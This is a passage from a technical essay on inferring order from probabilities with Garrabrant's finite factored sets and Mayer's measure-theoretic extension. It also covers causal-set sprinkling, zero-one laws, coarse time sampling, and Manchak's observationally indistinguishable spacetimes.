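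The proof turns events into polynomials. Let a and a′ be the probabilities of heads and tails for the first coin, and b and b′ those for the second. The event that the coins match becomes ab + a′b′, and the event that the first coin shows heads becomes a(b + b′). If an independence holds for all probabilities, the two sides of the equation that defines it must be the same polynomial. A polynomial can be split into irreducible factors in only one way, and Garrabrant uses this to show that the two sides can agree only if the relevant histories are disjoint.

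We can test this on the first coin and the question whether the coins match, whose histories overlap. After we cancel what the two sides of the equation share, they differ by

$$a'(b - b')$$

This is zero if the second coin is fair, so the two variables are then statistically independent. They are not structurally independent, because a slight bias in the second coin would make them dependent.

### An order from two digits

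Garrabrant's first example of inference uses the two-digit codes. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3 and V is 1 with probability 0.2, independently.

| Code | X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

The researcher knows only the four codes and their probabilities. Y is 1 with probability 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. For variables with two values, checking one combination is enough to test independence:

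| Pair | Probability that both are 1 | Product of the separate probabilities | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and V | 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Yes |
| X and Y | 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114 | No |
| Y and V | 0.14 | 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.076 | No |

The four codes may not distinguish every underlying state. A model therefore consists of a factored set and a rule that assigns a code to each of its states, and several states can share a code. A model fits if its structural independences agree with the independences and dependences in the data. The researcher concludes that X is before Y only if X is strictly before Y in every model that fits.

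The argument needs just two facts from the data: X and V are independent, and V is not constant. In any model that fits, H(X) and H(V) have no factor in common. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X, since X equals Y when V is 0 and differs from it when V is 1. The histories of Y and V together therefore fix X:

$$H(X) \subseteq H(Y) \cup H(V)$$

None of the factors in H(X) are in H(V), so they must all be in H(Y). This already makes X before Y. (The posted proof prints an intersection where this union belongs. Taken literally, that would leave X with an empty history and make it constant.)

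The same reasoning with X and V exchanged shows that H(Y) contains H(V). Since V is not constant, H(V) has at least one factor, and that factor is not in H(X). H(Y) therefore strictly contains H(X), which means X is strictly before Y in every model. By the same argument, so is V. The simplest model takes X and V as the factors and computes Y from them.

A causal graph on X and Y alone can't determine their order, because independence tests need a third variable. *Finite Factored Sets* argues that starting from a given pair of variables has kept people from asking the obvious next question, whether X is independent of a third variable V. If someone had included V, the PC algorithm would have found the same order, with Y as a collider between X and V, but factored sets don't require anyone to think of V beforehand.

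An arrow from Y to X can also reproduce all four probabilities, but it makes the independence of X and V a coincidence. If the arrow runs from X to Y, then Y is a copy of X with an error rate of 20 per cent, whatever X is. If it runs from Y to X, the error rate has to be about 10 per cent when Y is 0 and 37 per cent when Y is 1, and X and V are independent only because Y is 1 in 38 per cent of cases. If that figure rose to 50 per cent and the error rates stayed the same, the digits would differ in 13 per cent of cases when X is 1 and in 29 per cent when X is 0. Matthias Mayer, who co-wrote *Factored Space Models*, explains in a forum comment that the conclusion holds for causal models in which the independence is structural and not a coincidence of exact numbers.

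This is close to the additive-noise test in the previous section, which checks for a direction in which the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. Here V is the noise, and addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The additive-noise test assumes this form, whereas Garrabrant's method includes every variable on the codes, and V turns out to be independent of X.

### A chain of three digits

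In Garrabrant's other example, the codes have a third digit Z that depends on Y. Suppose Z is 1 with probability 0.9 when Y is 1 and 0.3 when Y is 0. X and V then each depend on Z, but each is independent of Z given Y. Y doesn't determine Z. From these facts and the independence of X and V, Garrabrant derives that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z.

The first half works as before. For the second half, H(Y) consists of the factors of X and those of V. Once we know Y, X and V determine each other, so the event that Y has a given value fails the rectangle condition for any set that contains some but not all of these factors. The history of X given Y is therefore all of H(Y). Because X and Z are independent given Y, the history of Z given Y contains none of these factors.

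The factors in H(Y) can therefore affect Z only by changing Y. At least one of them does affect Z, because Z depends on X, so a change in Y must sometimes change Z. This means every factor that can change Y can also change Z, so H(Z) contains all of H(Y). H(Z) also contains at least one other factor, because Y doesn't determine Z.

Garrabrant's model for this example shows why hidden states are useful. Its third factor has three values: set Z to 0, set Z to 1, or copy Y. Giving these values probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 produces the figures above. The model has 12 states but only 8 codes, because a Z of 1 looks the same whether it was set or copied.

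A causal graph on X, Y and Z alone can't determine this order, because a chain has no collider. Adding V makes the result worse this time. As with the dice, Y is a function of X and V, and Z is a noisy reading of Y, so the PC algorithm disconnects Z from all the other variables.

The factored-set method is weaker in other cases. In the ferry example, wind and engine faults were independent, and both were related to the late ferry. These facts alone don't place wind before the ferry in a factored set, because the history of wind might contain two factors, only one of which affects the ferry. They do rule out placing the ferry before wind, because the ferry shares a factor with engine faults and wind doesn't. The PC algorithm draws the arrow from wind to ferry only because it assumes that the list of variables includes every common cause.

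### Primitive and derived concepts

Garrabrant argues that the same inference can identify which concepts are more basic. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Following a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we could call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Grue and bleen seem artificial, but logic alone doesn't show why, because someone who grew up with these words could define blue as "a bleen 0 or a grue 1".

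Probabilities can break the tie. Suppose 30 per cent of symbols are 1s and, independently, 20 per cent are green. The symbols then match the earlier codes, with number as X, colour as V and grueness as Y. Number and colour are both strictly before grueness, so in this sense they are primitive and grueness is derived from them.

The ranking of the concepts depends on how the symbols were produced, not on the words used to describe them. If a printer chose number and grueness independently, colour would be the derived concept. If most 1s were green for some other reason, the method might have no independence to use, and it would then give no ranking.

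This reflects a disagreement about what a variable is. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant says there is nothing real about a variable beyond its information content, so if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third depends on. This suits a theory of agents, since an agent's forecast can be a coarse copy of the thing it forecasts (a later section discusses the loops this seems to create). But it erases a distinction that matters to anyone who wants to intervene. If a gauge always shows the wind speed exactly, then its reading and the wind speed are the same variable, and both are before the ferry's delay. Yet holding the needle still would not prevent the delay. The two are separate variables only if the set of possible states includes some in which the gauge is wrong.

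### How much rests on one equation

The whole inference about X and Y rests on an exact equation between the probabilities of the codes:

$$P(00)\,P(10) = P(01)\,P(11)$$

With the numbers above, 0.56 × 0.06 and 0.14 × 0.24 are both 0.0336. Four probabilities can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split, equal products mean that a different two of X, Y and V are independent. If all four probabilities are different, the products can be equal for at most one split, the one that pairs the largest with the smallest. If they are equal, only one variable can be the last.

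For most distributions, none of the equations holds. Real error rates are seldom the same for both values of X. If Y copied X with an error rate of 20 per cent when X is 0 and 21 per cent when X is 1, X and V would be slightly dependent and the argument would not apply, although the causal process would be almost the same.

Limited data creates the opposite danger, as with near-cancellation in causal graphs. In 200 codes, chance alone typically changes the gap between the two error rates by about 6 percentage points, so a true gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The researcher would then infer an order from an independence that doesn't exist.

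### When the coins are fair

If all four codes have probability 1/4, all three equations hold, so X, Y and V are pairwise independent. In a model that fits, no two of their histories could share a factor. But any two of the variables determine the third, so each history must lie within the other two combined. Only empty histories satisfy both requirements, and they would make all three variables constant. No model therefore fits these data, even though two fair coin tosses would produce them.

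The method also fails in less special cases. Suppose we classify houses by whether they are larger than the median and whether they cost more than the median. Of these houses, 40 per cent are large and expensive, 40 per cent are small and cheap, and 10 per cent fall into each of the two mismatched groups. The mismatched share is 20 per cent among large, small, expensive and cheap houses alike, so mismatch is independent of size and also of price. Under the method, the first independence implies that size comes strictly before price, and the second implies the reverse. The same happens with any two dependent yes-or-no variables that each split the cases in half, as long as neither determines the other. A researcher who checked only one of the independences would infer a definite order without seeing the contradiction.

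The method assumes that the probabilities of the factors are in general position, meaning that no special values produce extra independences. Faithfulness is the corresponding assumption for causal graphs. By the fundamental theorem, an independence that isn't structural fails for at least some probabilities. The polynomial equation that expresses it then holds only on a set of zero volume, so probabilities chosen at random from a continuous range will almost certainly violate it. But special values are common because people choose them on purpose, as when they make a coin fair or use the median to split cases in half.

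If all four codes are equally probable, rearranging them changes no probabilities and can turn any of X, Y and V into any other, so no method that uses only the probabilities can rank these variables. Similarly, a circle has no single longest axis because all its axes are equally long. A repaired method could return all the factorizations that the symmetry makes equivalent, rather than a single order. For the houses, it would allow either size or price to come first. It would still need a way to decide when a symmetry is real, since the frequencies in a sample are almost never exactly equal.

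### Can a computer find the order?

In 2021, Garrabrant left open whether this kind of inference is decidable, meaning whether some algorithm can always determine if a given order follows from a given list of independences and dependences. A computer can search the possible models from the smallest up. If the order doesn't follow, the search will eventually find a model that fits the list but violates the order. If the order does follow, the search never ends, because there are always larger models with more hidden factors to check.

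A limit on the size of the models worth checking would solve the problem if the algorithm could calculate it. Such a limit must exist for any given set of observable states, because the histories of finitely many variables can overlap in only finitely many ways.

Mayer said in a forum comment that a proof of decidability was in preparation and that work on efficient inference would probably follow. As of August 2026, Mayer had posted several times about extending the theory to infinite spaces but had not posted the proof, so decidability still seems to be an open question.

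Even a decidable problem may be too large to solve in practice. A complete list for three-digit codes covers every choice of X, Y and Z from 4,140 variables, or about 70 billion statements. With a fourth digit, the number of variables exceeds 10 billion. Adding facts to the list cannot undo an inference, so a researcher can work with a few well-chosen facts, as both of Garrabrant's examples do. But nobody has shown how to find the right facts efficiently, and a short list can be very misleading, as in the example of the houses.

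Garrabrant has sketched two further ideas but not developed them. The first is to infer order directly from the probabilities, without first reducing them to independences. Five binary factors have only five adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over ten observable states has nine, so the factors can produce only a small set of the possible distributions. The shape of that set could provide information about the factors even if no two variables are independent. The second idea is to allow for a filter that hides some states from the researcher, as when the islander made no entry on uneventful days. This would yield fewer but safer conclusions.

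### All the models that fit

Researchers in both fields look for what all the models that fit the data have in common. In physics, the models are spacetimes, and Malament's theorem, together with volume information, gives conditions under which any two spacetimes that fit exact data have the same geometry. Factored sets have no comparable theorem. More than one model always fits, because one can add a hidden factor that affects nothing observable, or split a factor with four values into two factors with two values each. A uniqueness theorem would have to treat such models as equivalent and specify which independences leave only one equivalence class.

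Until someone proves such a theorem, the researcher has to check each order against every model. For the three digits this gives a complete order of X, Y and Z, but for most distributions over the codes it gives no order at all. Physicists also don't need to assume general position to get uniqueness. Malament's theorem still applies to flat spacetime, which has as much symmetry as a spacetime can have. Garrabrant's method, however, has no model for four equally probable codes.

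## Refining the description towards the continuum

The examples so far have used finite descriptions, such as two-digit codes, a notebook with a few columns or a region with 1,000 elements. But wind speed can take any value and changes from moment to moment, so the islander could always record it more precisely or more often. In general relativity, spacetime is smooth. An order inferred from a coarse description is useful only if it still holds when the description becomes finer.

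### Ancestors and parents

If the islander adds a column for wave height and finds that wind delays the ferry only by raising waves, a path through wave height replaces the arrow from wind to ferry. Wind is still an ancestor of the delay, because the path leads from one to the other, but it is no longer a parent, because no arrow connects them directly.

Links in a causal set are just as fragile. If a new event lands between a and b in the five-event example, a still comes before b, but the link between them is gone. For a sprinkling of flat spacetime, we can calculate how quickly links disappear. Let m be the number of elements one would expect in the diamond between two ordered elements. The two have a link if the diamond happens to be empty, which has probability e<sup>−m</sup>. Among the links that leave an element within any fixed range of speeds, m then follows an exponential distribution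 with an average of one. Now suppose someone sprinkles extra points until the density is k times as high. A link survives with probability e<sup>−(k−1)m</sup>, so the share of links that survive is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-m}\, e^{-(k-1)m}\, dm = \frac{1}{k}$$

Doubling the density breaks half of the links, and a millionfold increase leaves one in a million intact. New links to the added elements replace the broken ones. Ordered pairs, however, stay ordered. In a smooth spacetime, there is another event between any two ordered events, just as there is another fraction between any two fractions, so there are no links.

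### Infinitely many neighbours

Even without refinement, links are an odd version of nearest neighbours, because every element in a sprinkling of unbounded flat spacetime has infinitely many of them. *Discovering the Discrete Universe* (2010) gives a short argument for this. Suppose a region near an element x has some chance p of containing an element linked to x. A change of velocity moves the region further along the light cone without changing its volume or p. Repeating the change gives an endless series of separate regions, each with chance p of containing an element linked to x.

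Boguñá and Krioukov (2026), in *Sampling biases in sprinkled causal sets*, derive how many links to expect if one counts only elements that a traveller from x could reach at up to a given speed. In four dimensions, their formula reduces to

$$6\,(\sinh 2\chi - 2\chi)$$

where the speed, as a share of the speed of light, is tanh χ.

| Highest speed counted (share of light speed) | Expected links to later elements |
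|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 39 |
| 99% | 565 |
| 99.9% | about 5,950 |
| 99.99% | about 59,900 |

Each additional nine in the speed multiplies the number of neighbours by about ten, whatever the density of the sprinkling. Most of these neighbours are far away by ordinary standards. If a traveller at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light ages one second on the way to a linked element, an observer who stays behind measures a journey of about 71 seconds.

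In curved spacetime the number can be finite, but *Out of Nowhere* notes that it is still very large unless spacetime bends on a scale close to the Planck length.

### No preferred direction

In *Discreteness without symmetry breaking*, Bombelli, Henson and Sorkin (2006) proved that, for sprinklings of unbounded flat spacetime, no rule derives a direction in spacetime (equivalently, the velocity of an observer) from the sprinkled points alone. So even a particular sprinkling, though an irregular scatter of points, favours no direction. A fair roulette wheel is different, because it favours no direction overall but each spin ends in a definite one.

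If a rule derives the direction from the points, then changing the velocity of the whole sprinkling must change the chosen direction to match. Suppose such a rule exists, and that for a random sprinkling the chosen direction falls within some range with probability 1 per cent. Sprinkling is statistically the same for all observers, so after a change of velocity the shifted range also has probability 1 per cent. Velocities can get arbitrarily close to the speed of light, so there are infinitely many shifted ranges that don't overlap. But 101 of them would have a total probability of 101 per cent, so the rule can't exist.

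In ordinary space, the rule "towards the nearest point" works. The proof fails there because turning eventually leads back to the starting direction, so only finitely many equal ranges of directions fit. In spacetime the rule fails because no sprinkled point is nearest. For any sprinkled point, the region of events with shorter elapsed times has infinite volume and so contains another sprinkled point.

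The theorem also excludes any finite set of directions, so attaching a graph with finitely many arrows at each element to a sprinkling requires adding a preferred direction. The causal graphs used in agent research usually give each variable only a few parents, so they can't completely describe such a spacetime. The causal order can, because it relates each element to infinitely many others.

*Are There Testable Discrete Poincaré Invariant Physical Theories?* (2018) objects that the theorem assumes only one given point. Two ordered elements already define a direction in smooth spacetime, from the earlier to the later, but leave all directions perpendicular to it equivalent. The sprinkled elements can then single out one of those perpendicular directions. The objection is correct, but it concerns rotations, for which the proof cannot work. Strictly, the theorem also applies only to unbounded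 flat spacetime, since the boundary of a finite region can supply a direction.

### When a larger region does not help

A computer can only simulate a finite region. Researchers usually hope that the edge will matter less as the region grows. In ordinary space it does, because an outer layer of fixed thickness makes up a shrinking share of a growing ball. But an observer's possible velocities form a hyperbolic space, in which volume grows exponentially with distance. In three-dimensional hyperbolic space, an outer layer one unit thick makes up about 86 per cent of a very large ball.

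This makes some averages ambiguous. One example is the average elapsed time along a link in four dimensions, in units where a diamond lasting one unit contains one element on average. The result is 0.91 if one counts links up to a maximum speed and then raises that speed, but 0.69 if one counts links up to a latest date and then postpones that date. Boguñá and Krioukov show that simulating a larger region doesn't remove this difference. They conclude that "a randomly chosen link" has no meaning in the infinite sprinkling, because one can't choose uniformly among infinitely many links. In two dimensions, the two averages do converge, but slowly.

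The order in which one enlarges the region and increases the density can also matter. Boguñá and Krioukov cite a discrete version of the wave equation's operator, which should give zero for a constant field. In two dimensions, its average tends to zero if the region stays fixed while the density ρ increases, but if the region becomes infinite first, the average is −2ρ times the field, which grows without limit as ρ increases.

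### A continuum from a list of events

A finer order can sometimes determine the continuum itself. √2 isn't a fraction, but pairs of fractions close in on it: 1.4 and 1.5, then 1.41 and 1.42, and so on. Mathematicians can construct all the real numbers this way, using only the order of the fractions. Martin and Panangaden's *A domain of spacetime intervals in general relativity* does the same for spacetime.

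The reconstruction starts with a countable, dense set of events. Countable means the events could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and dense means every region, however small, contains some of them. The only other information is which events can send a signal slower than light to which others. Each ordered pair (a, b) stands for the diamond between a and b. The pair (c, d) is finer than (a, b) if a comes before c and d comes before b, because its diamond then lies inside that of (a, b). The events of the full spacetime are the limits of finer and finer pairs.

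Martin and Panangaden proved that this procedure recovers the topology of any globally hyperbolic spacetime, meaning which events are near which. Globally hyperbolic spacetimes are the standard well-behaved kind, without loops in time or missing events inside a diamond. The procedure is defined without reference to spacetime, and applying it to the fractions produces the real numbers. Martin and Panangaden leave open which countable orders would produce a smooth spacetime.

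The construction doesn't work on a causal set, because it requires another element between any two ordered ones. In a dense set, counting events doesn't measure volume, so a fully refined order needs another source for the scale.

### Factored sets without arrows

Garrabrant expects factored sets to suit continuous time because both have ancestors but no parents. Structural time compares whole histories, so it doesn't matter whether anything lies between two variables. In the Game of Life, the square of initial cells that determines a later cell is the same whether or not anyone records the boards in between. Researchers can also replace a variable with a more detailed one without redrawing a graph.

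Refining the factors is riskier than adding variables. Suppose a single factor covers both wind and tide. The ferry's delay depends on the wind and on engine faults, and the depth of the harbour depends on the tide. The history of the depth is then contained in the history of the delay, so the depth comes strictly before the delay. If we split the factor into wind and tide, the two histories have nothing in common. Splitting factors can therefore remove an order, though it can never make structurally independent variables dependent. Garrabrant's inference guards against losing an order this way by accepting one only if it holds in every model that fits, including models with split factors.

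### Finitely many heads

The definition of a history fails when there are infinitely many factors. Suppose someone flips a coin infinitely many times, each flip is a factor, and the variable is whether finitely many flips land heads.

The flips from the second onwards are enough to answer the question, because one flip can't change whether the number of heads is finite or infinite. The same is true of the flips from the third onwards, or from the millionth. Every such tail of the sequence determines the answer, but no flip is in all of them. So there is no smallest set of flips that determines the answer, and the variable has no history.

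One could define the history as the intersection of all the sufficient sets. For this question, this intersection would be empty, as it is for a question with only one possible answer. The question would then be structurally independent of itself, although it has two possible answers.

This is less absurd than it sounds, because of Kolmogorov's zero–one law. If the flips are independent, the answer is independent of the first n flips, however large n is, because the later flips determine it. It is therefore independent of the whole sequence, and since the sequence determines the answer, the answer is independent of itself. If p is the probability of "yes", then

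$$p = p \times p$$

so p is either zero or one. With fair coins there are almost certainly infinitely many heads. If the nth coin lands heads with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, the expected number of heads is one, and there are almost certainly finitely many. The answer is always certain, but which answer it is depends on the probabilities.

The same equation limits what we can learn from a sprinkling. Dowker and Sorkin (2019), in *Symmetry-breaking and zero-one laws*, proved that a property of a sprinkling has probability zero or one if shifting the whole sprinkling by some fixed amount never changes whether it has the property. Their proof approximates the property by one that depends only on a bounded region, then shifts that region far enough that it doesn't overlap the original. The sprinklings in the two regions are independent, but the properties defined on them approximate the same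 property, so that property is independent of itself and its probability must be zero or one.

Suppose, for example, that sprinkled points could favour one direction of time. By symmetry, each direction would be favoured with the same probability, which is at most one half. The law then makes that probability zero, so the points contribute nothing to the arrow of time.

The fundamental theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many factors. Under the theorem, variables have disjoint histories exactly when they are independent for all probabilities on the factors. In an infinite sequence of coin flips, the questions "are all flips heads?" and "are all flips tails?" both depend on every flip, so they have the same history. But all heads can have a positive probability only if the later coins are almost certain to land heads, and all tails only if they are almost certain to land tails.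 At least one of the two therefore has probability zero, and an event of probability zero is independent of everything. The questions are thus independent for all probabilities on the factors, although their histories are not disjoint.

### Restricting the questions

In 2021 a researcher who writes as Diffractor extended factored sets to countably many factors by restricting which variables are allowed. Two sequences of flips are close if they agree for a long initial stretch, and an allowed variable must respect this closeness. One requirement is that if a series of states with the same value approaches a limit, the limit must have that value too.

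The question "Are there finitely many heads?" fails this test. A sequence of n heads followed by endless tails has finitely many heads, but as n grows, these sequences approach the all-heads sequence, which has infinitely many. "Are all flips heads?" fails too. Every yes-or-no question that passes depends on only finitely many flips. A variable with a continuous range can pass and still depend on every flip, as the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the flips does.

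For the allowed variables, smallest histories always exist, and Diffractor proved that disjoint histories imply independence, whatever the probabilities on the factors. The converse remained unproved. With infinitely many coins, the polynomials in Garrabrant's proof become sums of uncountably many terms, each with infinitely many variables. Filan had separately extended both directions to countably infinite sets of states, but with only finitely many factors.

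### Why probabilities enter the definition

Mayer took another approach, using measure theory, the general mathematics of probability. He began with finitely many factors that can each take infinitely many values, and found that a history can depend on which events have probability zero.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) gives an example with two factors, each of which produces a number between 0 and 1 and a label, A or B. Suppose someone learns the value of a variable Z, and this leaves four possible states, the combinations in which each factor produces either 0.4 with label A or 0.5 with label B.

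The four states form a rectangle, so by the finite theory the factors should still be independent. But an exact value of a continuous variable has probability zero, so we can only learn Z to within a small range and then let that range shrink. Each of the four states then becomes a small patch of states. In Mayer's construction, with both adjustable constants set to one quarter, three of the patches have equal areas, and the patch with two B labels has 15/16 of that area. Each factor has label A with probability 32/63. If the factors were independent, the probability that both have label A would be 0.258, but it is 16/63, or 0.254.

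If the only possible states were these four, all equally likely, the factors would be independent given Z. The history of the first factor given Z would then contain only that factor, while in the continuous case it contains both. No single history is right for both distributions. Mayer therefore fixes a reference measure, a probability distribution used to specify which events have probability zero. He considers only distributions that give probability zero to exactly the same events, and he treats two variables as the same if the probability that they differ is zero. A unique smallest history then always exists.

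The reference measure also resolves the puzzles about coins. With fair coins as the reference, the answer to "are there finitely many heads?" is "no" with probability 1, so the question's history is empty. The same is true of "are all flips heads?" and "are all flips tails?" If the reference gives all heads a positive probability, only the tails question of these last two has an empty history. In both cases their histories are disjoint, as the theorem requires.

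### The general theorem

With this definition, Mayer proved both directions of the fundamental theorem for any number of factors, even uncountably many. The central step replaces the polynomials. Suppose events A and B are independent in every permitted distribution. Let P and Q be two of these that differ only in the probabilities of a single factor. Their average is then also permitted, so A and B are independent in P, in Q and in the average. Writing out the three equations and cancelling gives

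$$\big(P(A) - Q(A)\big)\big(P(B) - Q(B)\big) = 0$$

A change to that factor can therefore alter the probability of A or of B, but not both. Mayer then shows that if some change to the factor affects A, no change to it can affect B. The full proof conditions on a third variable Z and shows that the factors that can affect a variable are exactly those in its history.

The finite theorem considers all probabilities on the factors, but a reference measure rules some of them out. With infinitely many fair coins as the reference, for example, one can't give every coin a 51 per cent chance of heads. In the long run, 50 per cent of flips are heads in one case and 51 per cent in the other, so each distribution gives probability zero to an event that is certain under the other. A 1948 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani gives the exact condition. For coins near 50 per cent, the squares of the changes must have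 a finite sum, which allows changes of 10 percentage points for the first coin, 5 for the second, 3.3 for the third and so on.

An agent that doesn't know the bias of its coins would want to treat that bias as a variable. It can do so by making the bias a factor and letting each flip depend on the bias and on separate noise. The history of the long-run share of heads then contains only the bias, although any tail of the flips also determines that share.

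### Continuous time remains difficult

Physics usually describes change in continuous time, and Garrabrant hoped to reach this case. Having uncountably many factors isn't enough. Even with a separate factor for every moment of an hour, any single yes-or-no question would depend on only countably many of those moments.

Many models of change are Markov processes, in which the past gives no further information about the future once the present is known. In discrete time, one can change the probabilities for any step without changing the others. Mayer considers it very likely that the theory extends to this case, because the proofs use no other property of the factors.

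In continuous time, the steps are no longer separate. Suppose a particle wanders at random, and someone adjusts the probabilities to favour paths that are far from their noon position at one o'clock. At half past twelve, the particle's noon position then helps to predict where it will be at one, even if its current position is known, so the process is no longer a Markov process. The movement over the hour consists of movements over shorter and shorter intervals, and one can't freely adjust the probabilities for the hour without disturbing how the shorter movements fit together. Mayer leaves open how to generalize the theory to such processes.

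### Recording every second step

Agents rarely have the finest description, so they also need to know what a coarse one conceals. Suppose two quantities change in discrete steps:

$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + \text{noise}$$

$$y(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) - 0.5\,y(t) + \text{noise}$$

The noise terms are independent, with variance one. x affects y, but y never affects x. Someone who records every step will find that x helps predict the next y, even when the current y is known.

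Now suppose they record only every second step. Over two steps, x can reach y by two routes. It can persist for a step and then affect y, which contributes 0.5 × 0.8, or it can affect y immediately and have that effect carried forward, which contributes 0.8 × (−0.5). The total is

$$0.8\,(0.5 - 0.5) = 0$$

Once the current y is known, the recorded x therefore does not help predict the next recorded y. The only remaining dependence is a correlation of 0.26 between x and y at the same time, which arises because a shock to x during the skipped step affects both by the next record.

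| Recorded | Effect of x on the next recorded y |
|---|---|
| Every step | 0.8 |
| Every 2nd step | 0 |
| Every 3rd step | 0.2 |
| Every 4th step | 0 |
| Every 5th step | 0.05 |

Recording less often can therefore make the arrow reappear. If y carried over with a factor of −0.7 instead of −0.5, the two-step effect would be −0.16, and x would seem to lower y when it actually raises it.

With normally distributed noise, no analysis of the two-step records can recover the direction. Consider a system in which y affects x instead:

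$$y(t+1) = 0.5\,y(t) + \text{noise}$$

$$x(t+1) = 0.53\,y(t) - 0.5\,x(t) + \text{noise}$$

If the noise in y has variance 1.51 and the noise in x has variance 0.66, this system produces the same two-step records as the original, apart from rounding. Both directions fit these records equally well, so the order can't be recovered from them. Histories don't help either. If the noise terms are the factors, a shock to x at a recorded step never affects y at any later recorded step, so no recorded x comes before a later recorded y in structural time.

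Other kinds of noise can preserve the direction. Suppose shocks are rare and always have size +1. Subtracting a quarter of the previous recorded values removes what carries over from them. In the original system, the remainder will sometimes be -0.5 for y and zero for x, because a shock to y changes sign over the skipped step. In the reversed system, x will sometimes be the only one to fall. Mingming Gong and colleagues proved in 2015 that, under mild conditions, one can recover a linear system of this type from such sparse records if the noise isn't normally distributed.

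Researchers often don't know how many steps their records skip. Sergey Plis and colleagues, also in 2015, developed methods that don't assume a number and return every causal graph that could explain the records at some rate. For the two-step records above, the answer has to include arrows in both directions.

Skipping elements of a causal set doesn't change the order of any remaining pair. Deleting half the elements at random does create new links, because some diamonds become empty.

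### Rates of convergence

Physicists can also say how good an approximation is. Madsen's bound on the error in the curvature shrinks at a known rate as the density increases, if the spacetime is smooth and the counts are even enough. Braun's theorem covers exact probabilities for all finite orders but doesn't give a rate.

Mayer's theorem describes infinite systems directly and has no counterpart to Madsen's bound. It doesn't show that the histories found in finer and finer finite descriptions approach the right one. The closest thing in his paper is a conjecture that a set of factors is independent of the rest given Z exactly when some sequence of finite descriptions, each satisfying the rectangle condition, converges to Z. Mayer doesn't specify the kind of convergence or give a rate, so even if the conjecture were proved, an agent still wouldn't know how fine its description has to be.

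A rate may be hard to find because rounding can destroy an independence. Suppose the wind is strong on half of the islander's windy days and moderate on the other half. The ferry has a 90 per cent chance of being late in strong wind and a 70 per cent chance in moderate wind, and the stall has the same chances of being closed. Ferry and stall are independent given the strength of the wind. But if the notebook records only "windy", a late ferry and a closed stall occur together on 65 per cent of windy days, where independence would require 64 per cent. A finer scale would shrink the gap, but some gap will usually remain as long as each category combines different strengths.

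A small error of this kind would be acceptable in a length or a curvature but not in a history, because the theory defines only exact independence, which requires that two histories share no factor. Bounding the error would require a measure of how nearly disjoint two histories are, and Mayer's definition doesn't include one.

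## What an observer inside a spacetime can recover

The reconstructions so far assume someone who can see the whole order at once. A real observer follows a single path through spacetime, called a worldline, and learns of other events only when their signals arrive. Signals can arrive in a different order from the events that produced them.

Suppose star A, 10,000 light-years from Earth, explodes in year 0 of Earth's calendar, and star B, 2,000 light-years away in the opposite direction, explodes in year 5,000. Astronomers on Earth see B explode in year 7,000 and A in year 10,000. Observers close to A see A explode in year 0 and B in year 17,000. The explosions are 12,000 light-years apart in space but only 5,000 years apart in time, so neither could have influenced the other. They have no causal order, although each group of observers sees one before the other.

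Event x comes before event y exactly when no possible observer sees y first, going by the first light to arrive from each. Suppose the first explosion lights up a dust cloud 500 light-years away. Some of the explosion's light could pass the cloud and continue alongside the cloud's own light, so no observer anywhere sees the cloud light up before seeing the explosion. Conversely, if x does not come before y, an observer at y sees y first.

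An observer can't tell from a single log which pairs of events are causally unordered, but can by comparing logs with other observers. With one dimension of space, two observers are enough if one is far to the left of all the events and the other far to the right. The times at which light from an event reaches them are, up to a constant, the event's light-ray coordinates u and v.

### Different spacetimes with the same view

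At best, an observer at some event could know everything in that event's past. In 1977 Clark Glymour and Malament asked whether even this would determine the rest of spacetime.

In one of Malament's examples, space is one-dimensional and forms a circle. The circle shrinks and then expands so fast that light never gets more than halfway round. Unrolling the circle gives an infinite line on which the same geometry repeats. Even observers who live forever see at most one circuit's worth of space, so they can't tell whether they live on the circle or on the line. In *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, Norton (2009) compares them to an ant on a huge sheet of paper. If the ant can survey only the 10,000 square feet around it, it can't tell a flat sheet from one rolled into a cylinder a mile around.

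Malament suspected that nearly every spacetime has such a double, and Manchak proved it in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* (2008). For every event in the original spacetime, the double contains an event with exactly the same past. The only exceptions are spacetimes in which some event has the whole of spacetime in its past, which requires loops in time.

Manchak builds the double by cutting and pasting. He lists events p₁, p₂, p₃, … whose pasts together cover the original spacetime, and takes one copy of the spacetime for each event, plus further copies to connect them. In the copy for p₁, he cuts a slit along a small region of space at one moment, outside the past of p₁, and makes the same slit in the first connector. He then glues the lower side of each slit to the upper side of the other, so anything that enters a slit in one copy comes out in the other. Another pair of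 slits joins the connector to the copy for p₂, and the chain continues without end.

The slit lies outside the past of p₁, so no signal from it can reach p₁, and the past of p₁ is the same as in the original. The same is true of every other event on the list. Any small patch of the chain also matches a patch of the original, so if Einstein's equation, or any other law about the immediate surroundings of an event, holds in the original, it holds in the chain too. But the chain as a whole is a different spacetime, with points missing around the rim of every slit.

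The theorem rules out deducing the global structure, but it doesn't affect the observer's knowledge of the past, since the two spacetimes agree about it. *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (Linford, 2026) describes a second theorem of Manchak's, from 2011, which lists properties that no observer can confirm, including global hyperbolicity and the absence of holes. The limitation may apply only to observers in the original spacetime, because someone in the chain might come across a slit and realize that they are not in the original.

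There is a similar asymmetry for loops in time. If a spacetime contains a loop, some observer could discover it, because the whole loop lies in the past of any event that comes after a point on it. If there are no loops, Malament argues, nobody can ever be sure of that, because the chain could include an extra piece with a loop that isn't in the past of any of the listed events. The theorem that causal order determines geometry up to scale applies only to spacetimes without such loops, so an observer can't confirm from past data that it applies to the whole of spacetime.

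### Can induction choose between them?

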